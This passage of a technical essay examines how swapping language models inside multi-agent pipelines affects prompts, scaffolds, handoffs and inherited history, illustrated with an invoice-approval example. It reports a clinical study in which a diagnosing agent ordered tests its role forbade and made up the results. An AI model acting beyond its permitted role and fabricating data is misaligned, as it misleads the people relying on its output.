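| Short instruction with two examples | 73.3% → 77.4% | 81.6% → 77.6% |

After the update, the short instruction's score on the comments fell by almost 10 points, while the score for the prompt with examples rose by 4. On the GitHub discussions, the score for the prompt with examples fell by 4. Developers who used the model's alias got this update automatically. A developer who had seen only the results for the comments might have added examples to every prompt and made the results on the GitHub discussions worse.

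There is reason for some caution about the size of these changes. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a model that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, better than any combination of model and prompt in the study. Accuracy on the comments therefore mostly measures how often a model wrongly labels a comment toxic. A change in a model's default answer could look like a change in skill, as with GPT-4 and prime numbers. Ma and colleagues report similar results for F1, which makes this less of a concern. The GitHub set is better balanced but small, and a 4-point change there corresponds to only seven discussions.

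Across all ten possible moves from an older to a newer model, 55% of the updates helped some prompts and hurt others. The prompt with the detailed definition was the most accurate on the comments for four models in a row, but on the fifth it fell almost 9 points behind the prompt with examples. The losses were also concentrated in toxic discussions, the cases that a moderator cares about, which made up 42.5% of the GitHub set but 90% of the answers that went from right to wrong.

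*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes two forced model upgrades at Tursio, which sells a search tool that turns business questions into database queries. The tool makes an average of 33 model calls per question. Tursio first moved from GPT-4-32k to GPT-4.5-preview because OpenAI was retiring the older model. OpenAI soon gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.5-preview too, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.1.

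Tursio's old prompts passed 100% of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 failed where the prompts left out instructions that GPT-4-32k hadn't needed. For example, a question about a trend "over time" implies that the results should be in date order, but GPT-4.1 often didn't sort them. It also shortened column names so that they no longer matched the database. GPT-4.5-preview had the same problems and some new ones, such as returning messages like "could not find" where the program expected a formatted answer.

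The fix was to spell out what the old model had inferred without being told. The prompt for extracting filters, once a few lines long, now specifies the output format, tells the model to infer columns that the question only implies, and explains what to return when there is nothing to filter. With prompts like this, some of them a page long, GPT-4.1 passed all the tests. The first migration took a couple of months, but Tripathi and colleagues say that a structured procedure and a separate set of 110 test questions cut the time to a couple of weeks.

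Both scores of 100% are partly a product of the method, because Tursio had developed the old prompts against this test suite for years and then revised the new ones until every test passed again. Any change to a system tuned to pass every test might lead to a 2% loss. The paper also doesn't report reruns, so some of the failures may be random variation between runs. The failure descriptions are more informative than the percentages, because they show specific dependencies on the old model that the developers didn't know about.

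Tursio's longer prompts may not suit later models. According to Tripathi and colleagues, OpenAI advised giving GPT-4.1 explicit instructions and ending the prompt by telling it to think step by step. By July 2026, OpenAI recommended that prompts for GPT-5.6 be shorter and describe the desired outcome, and it listed "think step by step" among the generic instructions to avoid. A company that followed the earlier advice would have to reconsider pages of prompt text.

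OpenAI also warns against repeating "ask first" so often that the model stops doing safe work. The invoice company could easily run into this. Suppose the old approving agent sometimes failed to apply the €10,000 rule, so someone wrote it into the prompt three times, each time more urgently. A new model that follows instructions more closely might start sending €2,000 invoices to a person as well. Invoices over €10,000 would still get human review, but the review queue would grow.

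OpenAI recommends running the new model with the old prompts first, then making small edits to fix the failures that occur. Rewriting every prompt before the upgrade would change the wording and the model together, making it hard to tell which one caused a failure. In a pipeline, this means testing and editing each agent's prompt separately. The four prompts at the invoice company compensate for different mistakes, so the same upgrade may affect each one differently.

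### Whether a scaffold tuned for one model helps another

Tools and control loops accumulate corrections, as prompts do. A developer might add a reminder after the tenth turn because the model tends to forget the tests, or an editing tool because the model makes typing errors on the command line. Researchers have recently automated this work and call it harness evolution. A language model reads the records of failed runs, edits the scaffold, and repeats this for several rounds, while the model inside the agent stays the same.

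Researchers can use these systems to test how well a tuned scaffold works after a model swap. They freeze the scaffold, put in a different model, and compare its score with the same model's score in the plain scaffold that the tuning started from. A higher score in the tuned scaffold means that the tuning still helps, but the new model may still behave differently from the old one.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, found clear gains. They started with a scaffold that had a single tool, a command line, and tuned it for ten rounds on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of technical work in a terminal. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort did the tasks, analyzed the failures and edited the scaffold. They then ran the frozen result on other models:

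| Model | Plain scaffold | Tuned scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 69.7% | 77.0% | +7.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | +10.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | +6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | +5.1 |

With GPT-5.4 itself, the gain was 2.3 points at both medium and very high reasoning effort. These results only show how the scaffold performs at a different setting of the same model, though they are sometimes counted as two more models. The gain at very high effort was small because the tuning had fitted the time limits to GPT-5.4 at high effort, so more runs exceeded the limit and counted as failures. The invoice company would have the same problem if it gave each approval thirty seconds and an upgrade raised the default reasoning effort. Its approving agent might reason better but finish fewer invoices.

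Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, got a much less encouraging result. They took ten scaffolds that various methods had tuned for one small commercial model and gave them to two other models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2. The tasks came from SWE-rebench, a collection of real software problems. On average, the benefit over the plain scaffold was close to zero. A selection of the ten shows the spread:

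| Scaffold | Qwen3-Coder-480B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.9% | 28.1% |
| Agentic Harness Engineering, rebuilt | 12.0% | 24.4% |
| HarnessX | 16.0% | 24.7% |
| HarnessX with VERSE's checking tools | 21.0% | 29.0% |
| Full VERSE | 12.7% | 28.7% |

HarnessX is an earlier method for evolving scaffolds. VERSE gives such methods tools for trying out an edit before adopting it, and the full version also lets the tuning model revise its own instructions. On DeepSeek, eight of the ten tuned scaffolds scored below the plain one. Most of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty, since the standard error of the plain score alone is 2.2 points.

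The two studies disagree about the same method. Wang and colleagues rebuilt Agentic Harness Engineering and found that its scaffold lost about 2 points on Qwen and 4 on DeepSeek. But their version had gained only 0.6 points on the model it was tuned for, compared with 7.3 in the original study. Nine of the ten scaffolds have published scores for their own model, with gains of 0.6 to 4.3 points. Scaffolds that help their own model so little have little benefit to carry over to another, so the average near zero is weak evidence that the benefit of good tuning disappears after a swap.

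The choice of tasks probably explains more of the conflict. Lin and colleagues tested the new models on the same 89 tasks they had used for tuning. The tools and lessons the scaffold had collected from those tasks could help any model that attempts them again. When they kept GPT-5.4 but switched to 500 different software tasks, the tuned scaffold scored 75.6% and the plain one 75.2%, a difference of two tasks, though the tuned scaffold used 12% fewer tokens. Wang and colleagues kept their test tasks separate from the tuning tasks, so they were testing their scaffolds on a new model and new tasks at the same time.

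The invoice company's work falls between these two setups. It never processes the same invoice twice, but next month's invoices will come from mostly the same suppliers and raise the same questions about freight and missing delivery records. A tool built to read Supplier 212's order numbers should help the new model as well. Neither study tested this kind of repeated work, so the company can't assume either figure applies to it.

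### Common tool errors and individual quirks

In the table, HarnessX with the checking tools raised Qwen's score by 7 points, far more than any other scaffold. Wang and colleagues compared Qwen's runs on all 108 test tasks with and without this scaffold.

In the plain scaffold, Qwen edited files by writing long commands that contained the new text. Command lines treat quotation marks and some other characters specially, so these commands often broke. The tuned scaffold offered an editing tool that avoids the problem by taking the text directly, and Qwen used it in all 108 tasks. Eight tasks went from failed to solved, and in each of them the earlier attempt had broken on quotation marks before the edit reached the file. Those eight are 7.4% of the tasks, about the size of the whole gain.

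The full VERSE scaffold, which contained fixes for the small model's particular behavior, didn't help Qwen. Wang and colleagues suggest that fixes transfer when they address tool errors common across models, but not when they address one model's quirks.

A second experiment also fits this explanation. Repeating the swap on Terminal-Bench, with scaffolds tuned for that test, produced no comparable jump. The agent there doesn't pass edits through quoted commands, so it doesn't have the problem an editing tool would fix. DeepSeek's result fits too, though less neatly. It gained less than a point from the scaffold that helped Qwen so much, and it was already better than Qwen at basic tool use.

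DeepSeek's result also shows that a "common" problem may not affect every model equally. The quoting problem affected the small model and Qwen, but apparently not DeepSeek to the same degree. A more careful rule would be that a fix helps the new model if the new model has the same problem. That is almost true by definition, but operators can still use it. Before an upgrade, they can identify the mistake that each tool and reminder in the scaffold was meant to prevent, and test whether the new model makes that mistake without it.

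The evidence for the explanation is also thin. It comes mainly from one scaffold and one model, and Wang and colleagues looked for the cause after seeing the result. Besides the editing tool, the successful scaffold had fixes for two common errors in the environment and reminders that became more insistent if the agent hadn't edited a file or run the tests. Adding only the editing tool to the plain scaffold would show whether the tool was enough. A stronger test would be to label each fix as general or model-specific before swapping the model, and then see which ones helped.

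Lin and colleagues make a related claim, that tools and stored facts carry over to other models while written strategy in the prompt doesn't. They added each part of their tuned scaffold to the plain one separately. The stored lessons alone raised the score from 69.7% to 75.3% and the tools alone to 73.0%, while the new system prompt alone lowered it to 67.4%. But they ran this comparison on GPT-5.4, the model the scaffold was tuned for, so it shows that the prompt didn't work well without the other parts and isn't direct evidence about other models. Tursio's experience suggests that prompts are fragile after a model swap, but Tursio didn't compare them with tools.

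### Repairing the scaffold after a swap

If the old scaffold no longer fits, the operator can tune it again for the new model, but this can also make results worse. When Wang and colleagues allowed two more rounds of tuning after the swap, HarnessX improved from 24.7% to 31.2% on DeepSeek and from 16.0% to 22.8% on Qwen, but another method's scaffold fell from 26.9% to 22.8% on DeepSeek.

They conclude that starting from an old scaffold may be a practical way to move to a new model, because the best result from an old scaffold beat the best result from a fresh start on both models. That comparison favors the old scaffolds because there were ten of them and only two fresh starts. The best of ten will usually look better than the best of two even if the starting point makes no difference.

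The logs also show that repairs often cause new failures. Across 18 tuning runs on SWE-rebench, the edits fixed 148 tasks in the validation set and broke 134. These counts include only changes that appeared again in a rerun, so they aren't just noise. Of the tasks that the model writing the edits predicted it would fix, only about one in ten passed in the next round.

Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in their system. Before each round, the tuning model had to predict which tasks its edits would fix and which they might break. It predicted about half of the fixes but only 11% of the new failures. An operator who asks a model to repair the scaffold after an upgrade should therefore expect the repair, like the upgrade, to cause negative flips, and shouldn't rely on the model to predict which tasks will break.

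In *Harness²*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) start every task from the same basic scaffold and adapt it to that task, using a library of earlier scaffolds and notes on when each change helped. They argue that directly inheriting a highly tailored scaffold adds noise when the tasks change. In all four combinations of two models (GLM-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two basic scaffolds, a single round of adaptation raised scores on three tests of professional work, by up to 11.5 points on one of them. This shows that the same tuning procedure can work for different models, but not that the scaffold it produces for GLM-5 would help Gemini. The system also has to run each task several times before it delivers a result.

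These experiments each concern a single agent. *HarnessNet* (Qiu, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2026) tuned the scaffolds of several agents that pass work to one another. Each agent has its own tuning model, which sees only that agent's records and the feedback from the agents that receive its output. The feedback starts with the result of the whole task and travels backward through the pipeline. If the invoice company made a wrong payment, the payment agent's tuning model would send negative feedback to the approving agent's tuning model, which would then send feedback to the checking agent's.

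Qiu and colleagues report that the tuned scaffolds remained effective after they replaced the models, though the benefit may have been smaller than before. Tuning agents together also makes them depend on each other. The checking agent's scaffold adapts to the way the reading agent writes its messages, including its usual mistakes. If the company later upgrades only the reading agent, the checking agent will still correct for some errors that the reading agent no longer makes.

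## How a change in one agent affects the others

When one agent gets a new model, the next agent in the pipeline receives different messages. The operator tested that agent on the old model's messages, and its decisions can change in response to the new ones even if the agent itself stays the same.

### One invoice through four agents

Suppose the invoice company upgrades only its reading agent. Supplier 212 then sends an invoice for €10,090, of which €9,850 is for goods and €240 for freight. The purchase order is for €9,850, because this supplier bills freight separately.

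The old reading agent would have reported one amount, €10,090. The checking agent would have found that this was 2.4% above the order, looked up the 3% allowance in the notes file and written "order 4471 matches, €10,090, freight 2.4% over". The approving agent would have sent the invoice to a person because the amount was above €10,000.

The new reading agent reports an amount of €9,850 and puts the freight in a separate field, which is arguably a better reading of the invoice. The checking agent compares €9,850 with the order, finds no difference and writes "order 4471 matches, €9,850". The approving agent releases the invoice because the amount is below €10,000. The payment agent works from the full record, so it adds the freight back and queues a transfer of €10,090 that no person has seen.

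The old model happened to include freight in the "amount", and the other agents relied on this although nobody had written it down. The new model leaves freight out, which causes a mistake even though each agent would pass a test of its own job. Someone looking for the mistake would probably start with the approving agent, whose model hasn't changed.

This problem was known before engineers built pipelines from language models. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) define a self-defeating improvement as an update that improves one model at its own task but worsens a second model that uses its output, even after engineers retrain the second model. They produced such cases in a system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images. One cause they identify, which fits the invoice example, is that the first model's test may ignore errors that matter to the second. Another is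 that the second model may be too simple to use the better output. The invoice company is in a weaker position than engineers who retrain the second model, because it doesn't retrain its checking agent at all.

### How many cases four stages can break

Now suppose the company upgrades all four agents. Each stage newly fails on 3% of invoices, and a failure at any stage spoils the result. The total depends on whether the stages fail on the same invoices:

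| Where the failures fall | Calculation | Share spoiled | Out of 10,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the same invoices | 3% | 3% | 300 |
| Independently of each other | 1 − 0.97⁴ | 11.5% | about 1,150 |
| Always on different invoices | 4 × 3% | 12% | 1,200 |

The last two results are close because, at such low rates, few invoices fail twice by chance. Some overlap is likely in practice, since a smudged scan is hard for every agent and four agents on one model may make the same mistakes. Overlapping failures affect fewer invoices but are harder to catch, because the checking agent fails on the invoices where it should have corrected the reading agent.

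A little evidence supports the independent case. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, simulated a software team with a product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester. They switched one role at a time from Qwen Plus to the weaker Qwen1.5 32B, then weakened several roles together. The team's performance roughly matched the product of the separate effects, as in the 0.97⁴ calculation. But a weak engineer was enough to make the project fail, so the rule is of little use for predicting completion rates when the engineer is weak. They also ran each setup only ten times.

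The true total can be below 3% if a later agent catches an earlier agent's mistake, or above 12% if the company measured the 3% on the wrong input. For example, testing the new checking agent on stored messages from the old reading agent would miss the €10,090 payment.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how outdated messages affect training in *TeamTR*. They fine-tuned teams of small models one agent at a time, either reusing conversations recorded before the first update or generating new ones after each update. The mismatch grew almost with the square of the number of agents when conversations were reused, and roughly in proportion to that number when they were fresh. With eight agents, accuracy on a math test was 58.7% with reused conversations and 87.9% with fresh ones. Testing a pipeline doesn't change the models as training does, but in both cases old recordings misrepresent what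 each agent will receive.

### Continuing another model's conversation

Khraishi and colleagues measured how a model performs when it takes over a conversation that another model began. One model, the prefix model, wrote every turn except the last, and a second, the suffix model, wrote the last one. They ran all 81 combinations of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two tests. For prefix model A and suffix model B, the switch effect is the average over all conversations of:

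Δ(A→B) = score when A begins and B finishes − score when B writes everything

One test, CoQA, is a series of questions about a passage, scored by the word overlap between the last answer and a reference answer. The other, Multi-IF, adds checkable instructions over three turns, such as a length limit or a required keyword. A conversation succeeds only if it satisfies all of them by the end.

On Multi-IF, the effects ranged from −8 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5 nano, to +13 points, when GPT-5 nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CoQA, they reached about 4 points in either direction. Of the 72 combinations of two different models, 16 on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF showed an effect at the 95% confidence level. Chance alone would produce three or four on each benchmark.

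The Multi-IF score also depends on how well the prefix model followed the early instructions, so some of the 13-point gain may come from Sonnet's better work in the first two turns rather than from a reaction to another model's style. The CoQA results are clearer evidence that the prefix model influences the suffix model, because the passage stays in the context throughout. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the suffix model sometimes follows the earlier answers instead of going back to the passage. A checking agent that receives both the scanned invoice and the reading agent's summary could make the same mistake.

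They then split each effect into parts:

Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + ε

Here μ is the average effect of a switch. The prefix influence α(A) is how much model A tends to help or harm whichever model follows it, and the suffix susceptibility β(B) is how model B tends to react to conversations it didn't write. ε is the remainder specific to the pair. The first three terms explained 70% of the variance on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF, so an operator could estimate most of the risk from two numbers per model instead of testing every pair. But susceptibility barely carried over from one test to the other (a correlation of about 0.2, compared with 0.6 for prefix influence). The invoice company would therefore have to use its own invoices to measure how its checking agent reacts when another agent's model changes.

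Most of the 72 switches don't resemble an upgrade. The closest is from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, where scores fell 1.5 points on CoQA and rose 1 point on Multi-IF, both within the 95% margin of error. Khraishi and colleagues note that switches among the three GPT-5 models hardly changed CoQA scores, and suggest that shared conventions help. But one of those switches moved the Multi-IF score by more than 10 points, so staying with one provider's models doesn't ensure stable performance.

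These results apply most directly to an agent that continues its predecessor's own record. They apply somewhat less directly to messages between agents, because the checking agent has always read text from another agent and may treat it as a report to verify. I expect the direction of the handoff to matter in a pipeline too, and some handoffs to help. The effects are unlikely to be the same size, because the conversations involved no tools and ended after one turn by the new model, while in the invoice pipeline further agents act on the result and could either correct an error or pay the invoice without correcting it.

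### A team of the best components

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether combining the best agent for each task produces the best team. The study used the records of 2,400 real patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. It divided diagnosis into ordering tests, interpreting lab values and naming the condition.

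Eight models first did all three jobs alone on 1,190 cases. Bedi and colleagues took the top model for each job and combined them into a "best of breed" team. They then compared it with 25 other teams on another 1,190 cases:

| | Best-of-breed team | Most accurate team |
|---|---|---|
| Orders tests | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Interprets lab values | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Names the condition | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
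| Correct diagnoses | 67.7% | 77.4% |
| Stopped ordering tests too early | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Invented test results | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Many of the errors arose from the handoff between the first agent and the last. GPT-4o sometimes stopped before ordering an essential test, particularly a scan for pancreatitis. Gemini then lacked the information to make a diagnosis, so it tried to order tests itself, which its role didn't allow, and made up the results. Gemini had been the most accurate of the eight models at diagnosis when working alone, with 78% accuracy.

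Calling the 77.4% team the most accurate slightly overstates its accuracy, because it was the best of 26 teams tested on the same cases. But the best-of-breed team's poor result doesn't depend on comparing it with the top team, since it was more accurate than only two of the other 25.

Bedi and colleagues blame incompatible communication styles. I think the way they chose the first agent explains at least as much. They scored test ordering by the share of recommended categories covered, divided by the number of tests ordered, which rewards an agent for ordering few tests. Across all systems, this score had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy. So GPT-4o was the best component by a measure that didn't capture what the diagnosing agent needed. This is the first cause that Wu and colleagues describe.

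The evidence that mixing models does harm is weak. Median accuracy was 74.3% for teams with one model in all three roles, 74.8% for teams with two models and 71.2% for teams with three. Only six teams had three different models, the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the winning team used more than one model. The single-model median leaves out a team of three DeepSeek agents that scored 54%, so sharing a model doesn't ensure that agents work well together.

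Other research found that choosing the best model for each role usually works. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) assigned models role by role and improved accuracy by 5% to 70% over using any one model throughout. In one test, the first agent finds a question in a table of 200 entries and the second answers it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right question but could get the arithmetic wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arithmetic perfectly but could pick the wrong question. With Claude finding the question and Gemini answering it, the system got every answer right.

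Their method assumes that a better model in one role never makes another role worse, though they acknowledge that this doesn't always hold. It plausibly holds for the table, because the first agent passes on only one short sum. But the diagnosing agent needs a whole set of findings and can't tell which tests are missing only because nobody ordered them. An invoice falls between the two. A company can make its handoffs more like the table's by defining each field exactly, such as by stating whether "amount" includes freight.

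Researchers often don't measure such effects. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, examined 94 records from studies that replaced or evaluated one part of an agent, such as the rule for choosing a tool. Only 33 compared how well the agent completed its tasks. Zhang and Chang picked these records for discussion, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

### Swapping models inside a team

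A few experiments replace a model inside a team and keep everything else the same. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with teams that ran entirely on GPT-5.4 and switched one or more agents to the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, with the same roles, prompts and tools. On a programming test, the original teams solved about 64% of problems, teams with one agent replaced solved 68.25%, and teams with four replaced solved 57.75%. On office tasks, replacing up to three agents raised the success rate by 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points but increased token use by 19% to 73%.

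Lu and colleagues estimated how much each replacement would help, then replaced agents in that order, starting with the most promising. Later replacements should therefore do less good or more harm even if the agents don't affect one another, so the results don't show that partial replacement is generally better.

They also found that the effect depends on which agent changes and what the operator measures. In a medical team running on GPT-5 mini, switching the safety reviewer to Qwen 3.5 lowered diagnostic accuracy by 1 point and the score on an ethics test by 8. Switching the specialist instead raised the ethics score by 6 points and lowered accuracy slightly. Someone who checked only the diagnoses would have seen little difference between the two swaps.

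In the team simulated by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, a weaker tester lowered the share of the project that got finished but made the team look more efficient, because the tester sent less work back to the engineer. The invoice company could see a similarly misleading improvement on its dashboard if a new checking agent raised fewer objections, because invoices would move faster and cost less to process.

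Xie and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles an upgrade. They trained a team of three Qwen2.5 models, then replaced the smallest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, with the newer Qwen3-8B. The team's score on a math competition immediately fell by 18% and recovered only gradually with more training. The drop largely disappeared when they first trained the new model on 500 sample situations to respond more like the agent it replaced. The other two models had trained alongside the old agent, so they probably depended on its particular behavior more than agents that only share prompts would. A company that uses models through an API usually can't retrain the new model this way, but it can specify the old message format in the prompt.

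An agent that receives text can still read it after the sending model is replaced. Some experimental multi-agent systems instead pass on a model's internal numerical representations, using a connector trained for one pair of models. In *LatBridge*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the sending model in such a pair and kept the connector. The receiving model kept at most 10% of the benefit of communication on math problems, and none on a test of household tasks. Such a large loss is easier to notice than a small error such as a missing €240.

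None of these experiments upgrades a prompted pipeline to the next version of its model and compares its decisions, case by case, with those from a rerun of the unchanged pipeline. No published experiment seems to do this, so the size of the effect in an ordinary upgrade is unknown.

### Upgrading one agent or all of them

Upgrading one agent at a time makes problems easier to trace. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (Prasad, 2026) describes how developers at Salesforce can replace one model in a live system and compare versions while the other models stay fixed. This shortened the average cycle for improving a model from two or three weeks to two or three days. But a model could meet its own response-time target while the whole system was too slow, so Salesforce began to track complete requests as well. For the same reason, the company has to check the pipeline's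 final payments as well as each agent's decisions.

The disadvantage of going one at a time is that the pipeline passes through mixtures the company doesn't intend to keep. With four agents, there are three of these between the old pipeline and the new one, and each can have its own faults. The separate results don't necessarily add up, either. Suppose the company tries all four combinations of old and new reading and checking agents:

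| | Old checking agent | New checking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old reading agent | 90% correct | 92% |
| New reading agent | 87% | 95% |

Tested alone, the new reading agent lowers the score by 3 points and the new checking agent raises it by 2. Adding these effects predicts a score of 89% with both agents replaced, but the actual score is 95%, perhaps because only the new checking agent uses the separate freight field. Zhang and Chang describe the general rule that the effect of replacing both agents equals the effect of the first change plus the effect of the second measured with the first in place. A company that rejected the new reading agent after testing it alone would never discover the better pair. Two upgrades that each help alone could just as easily do harm together.

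Upgrading all the agents at once avoids these mixtures, but it also changes every message in the pipeline. The prompts still contain corrections for the old model's messages, and scaffolds that adapted to one another, as in HarnessNet, may no longer match. If results get worse, the company has four possible causes to investigate. It may also lose a benefit of a mixed pipeline, since a checking agent on a different model may catch errors that the reading agent's own model would repeat.

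A partial upgrade can also waste some of the new model's ability, especially when agents discuss a problem and settle on a joint answer. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that such teams did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member on demanding tests, partly because they compromised between good and bad answers. Teams with a saboteur lost little, apparently because they compromised in the same way. The invoice agents work in sequence and don't vote, so the other agents can't outvote the reading agent, whether its reading is good or bad.

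When a company replaces an invoice clerk, most of the clerk's colleagues usually stay. They notice that the new clerk leaves out freight, explain why it matters and check the next few invoices more carefully. In a full model upgrade, every agent is new on the same day. In a partial one, the old agents stay, but they don't train the new ones unless someone has built a way for them to do so, and their models don't learn from the new agents' mistakes. *Relic* (2026) describes a system that does part of what colleagues would do by attaching agreed procedures to a role, so a replacement reviewer with an empty private memory has the same obligations as the one it replaced. This helps with rules the agents have already recorded, but the invoice company's freight rule existed only in the old model's behavior.

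## What the new model takes over from the old one's history and memory

An unwritten rule like the one about freight can survive an upgrade if the new model's context includes examples of the old model applying it. Suppose the invoice company's scaffold gives the reading agent its last fifty extractions before each new invoice. Right after the upgrade, all fifty come from the old model, and every amount includes freight. The new model would probably follow the pattern, and the €10,090 invoice would go to a person as before.

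The fifty extractions are inherited history, a record of another model's earlier work that the new model reads and continues. In behavior transfer, the new model adopts habits shown in that record. This can preserve useful habits, but the new model may also copy the old one's mistakes and do worse than it would have without the record.

### Measuring how far a habit carries over

*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang et al., 2026) tested how one model's history affects a second model that takes over partway through a series of connected tasks. In one series, an agent buys six compatible products on a shared budget, one per session. In another, it plans a trip and adds a traveler each time, and in a third it answers research questions that build on one another. The first model did about a quarter, half or three quarters of each series. The second model did the rest, with the first model's full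 record, including its reasoning, in its context. For comparison, the second model also did each whole series alone.

For each habit, they calculated a normalized shift:

π = (v after swap − v recipient) / (v source − v recipient)

Each v is an average count, such as the average number of words in a search query. "Source" is the old model and "recipient" is the new one, each working from its own history. "After swap" is the new model working from the old one's history. A π of 0 means that the new model kept its own habit, and a π of 1 means that it fully adopted the old model's. A negative π means that the new model moved away from the old model's habit, and a π above 1 means that it overshot that habit.

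In the shopping tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-4B used 3.82 words per query on average, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B used 8.18. After inheriting the small model's record, the larger one used about 4.47:

π = (4.47 − 8.18) / (3.82 − 8.18) = −3.71 / −4.36 = 0.85

The larger model's queries had shortened 85% of the way to the small model's query length. In the other direction, the small model's queries grew to about 7.9 words, a shift of 0.94.

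A bad habit could also carry over more strongly than the matching good one. Working alone, the small model ended 17% of its shopping sessions without buying anything, compared with 1% for the larger model. The larger model's rate rose to about 14% when it was given the small model's record, while the small model's rate fell only to about 15% with the larger one's record.

These figures don't show what share of all behavior carries over. Choi and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 suggest features, then mostly kept those that clearly separated the two Qwen models. They also left out comparisons in which two models barely differed, because dividing by a tiny gap would make π meaningless.

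They then tried two ways of editing the record at the swap. One removed the old model's reasoning but kept its actions and their results. The other replaced each session with a summary. The table shows π for the larger Qwen model after it inherited the small one's shopping record:

| Habit | Full record | Reasoning removed | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per query | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Queries that contain a number | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
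| Dollar amounts in the reasoning | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Adding up the budget | 0.85 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

The new model picked up the old model's reasoning habits only when it could see that model's reasoning, but it could pick up the wording of queries from the actions alone. This matters for companies that use closed models, because Claude, GPT and Gemini don't expose their raw reasoning through their standard interfaces. A successor could still learn how to search from a record of their tool calls.

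Some of the remaining 0.46 may not be behavior transfer. The small model also wrote shorter queries than usual after reading summaries of the larger model's work, so summaries may shorten queries regardless of which model's work they describe.

### Why a model copies what it reads

Language models are good at continuing a pattern from a few examples, and an agent's record looks like a set of examples. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that agents imitate even their own earlier turns. As the conversation gets longer, the model gives more weight to its earlier responses, especially to the words at the same position in each response as the word it is writing.

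They also tested whether deleting history helps. On eight kinds of tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with its full history and 68.9 when the scaffold periodically deleted all but the latest turn. Adding a summary of the deleted turns gave 68.8, so the benefit seems to come mainly from removing the old turns.

No model changed in these experiments, but a scaffold usually presents the old model's turns to the new model as its own, so the same tendency probably explains much of behavior transfer. The attention measurements are weaker evidence than the effect of deleting turns, because they show only that imitation and this attention pattern occur together.

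*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. Invoices from the same supplier look nearly identical every month, so the invoice company should expect the new model to imitate the old one's stored outputs closely. That would help with Supplier 212's freight, but it would be harmful if the old agent had also overlooked a duplicate invoice from that supplier.

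### When the old record helps and when it hurts

Choi and colleagues compared each new model's score after a swap with its score when it did the whole series alone. The difference between these scores closely followed the difference in ability between the two models, with a correlation of 0.93 across 18 combinations of swap and task. Models generally did better with a stronger model's record and worse with a weaker one's.

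A weaker model makes more mistakes, so its successor inherits wrong purchases and a partly spent budget. To check whether this, rather than habits, explained the correlation, the researchers kept only the runs in which both histories had succeeded and failed at the same points. The correlation was still 0.91.

That correlation makes the remaining effect look larger than it is, because it doesn't depend on the size of the changes. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B lost 33.4 points with the small model's record over all runs, but 14.5 in the matched runs. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in travel planning, the loss shrank from 13.4 points to 0.6. The matched runs cover fewer and possibly easier series, but they suggest that inherited failures cause a good part of the loss. Even matched histories can differ, since two wrong purchases may cost different amounts.

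Editing the record is a better test of whether its form matters, because the earlier purchases and plans stay exactly the same. These are the average percentages of later tasks completed across the three kinds of series:

| Old model → new model | New model alone | Full record | Reasoning removed | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B → Qwen 27B | 43.3 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen 4B → DeepSeek | 49.8 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
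| Qwen 27B → Qwen 4B | 12.2 | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek → Qwen 4B | 12.2 | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

When the stronger model took over, summaries worked best, recovering about a third of the loss for Qwen and almost half for DeepSeek. The rest of the loss probably comes largely from the earlier mistakes themselves, which a better description can't undo.

When the weaker model took over, it did best with the full record and lost most of the benefit when given summaries instead. This was clearest in shopping, where the small Qwen model scored 47.5 with the larger one's full record but 10.7 with summaries, slightly less than it scored on its own. Choi and colleagues note that the record contains both useful facts and examples of good practice, and the experiment doesn't show which of these the small model lacked when it had only summaries.

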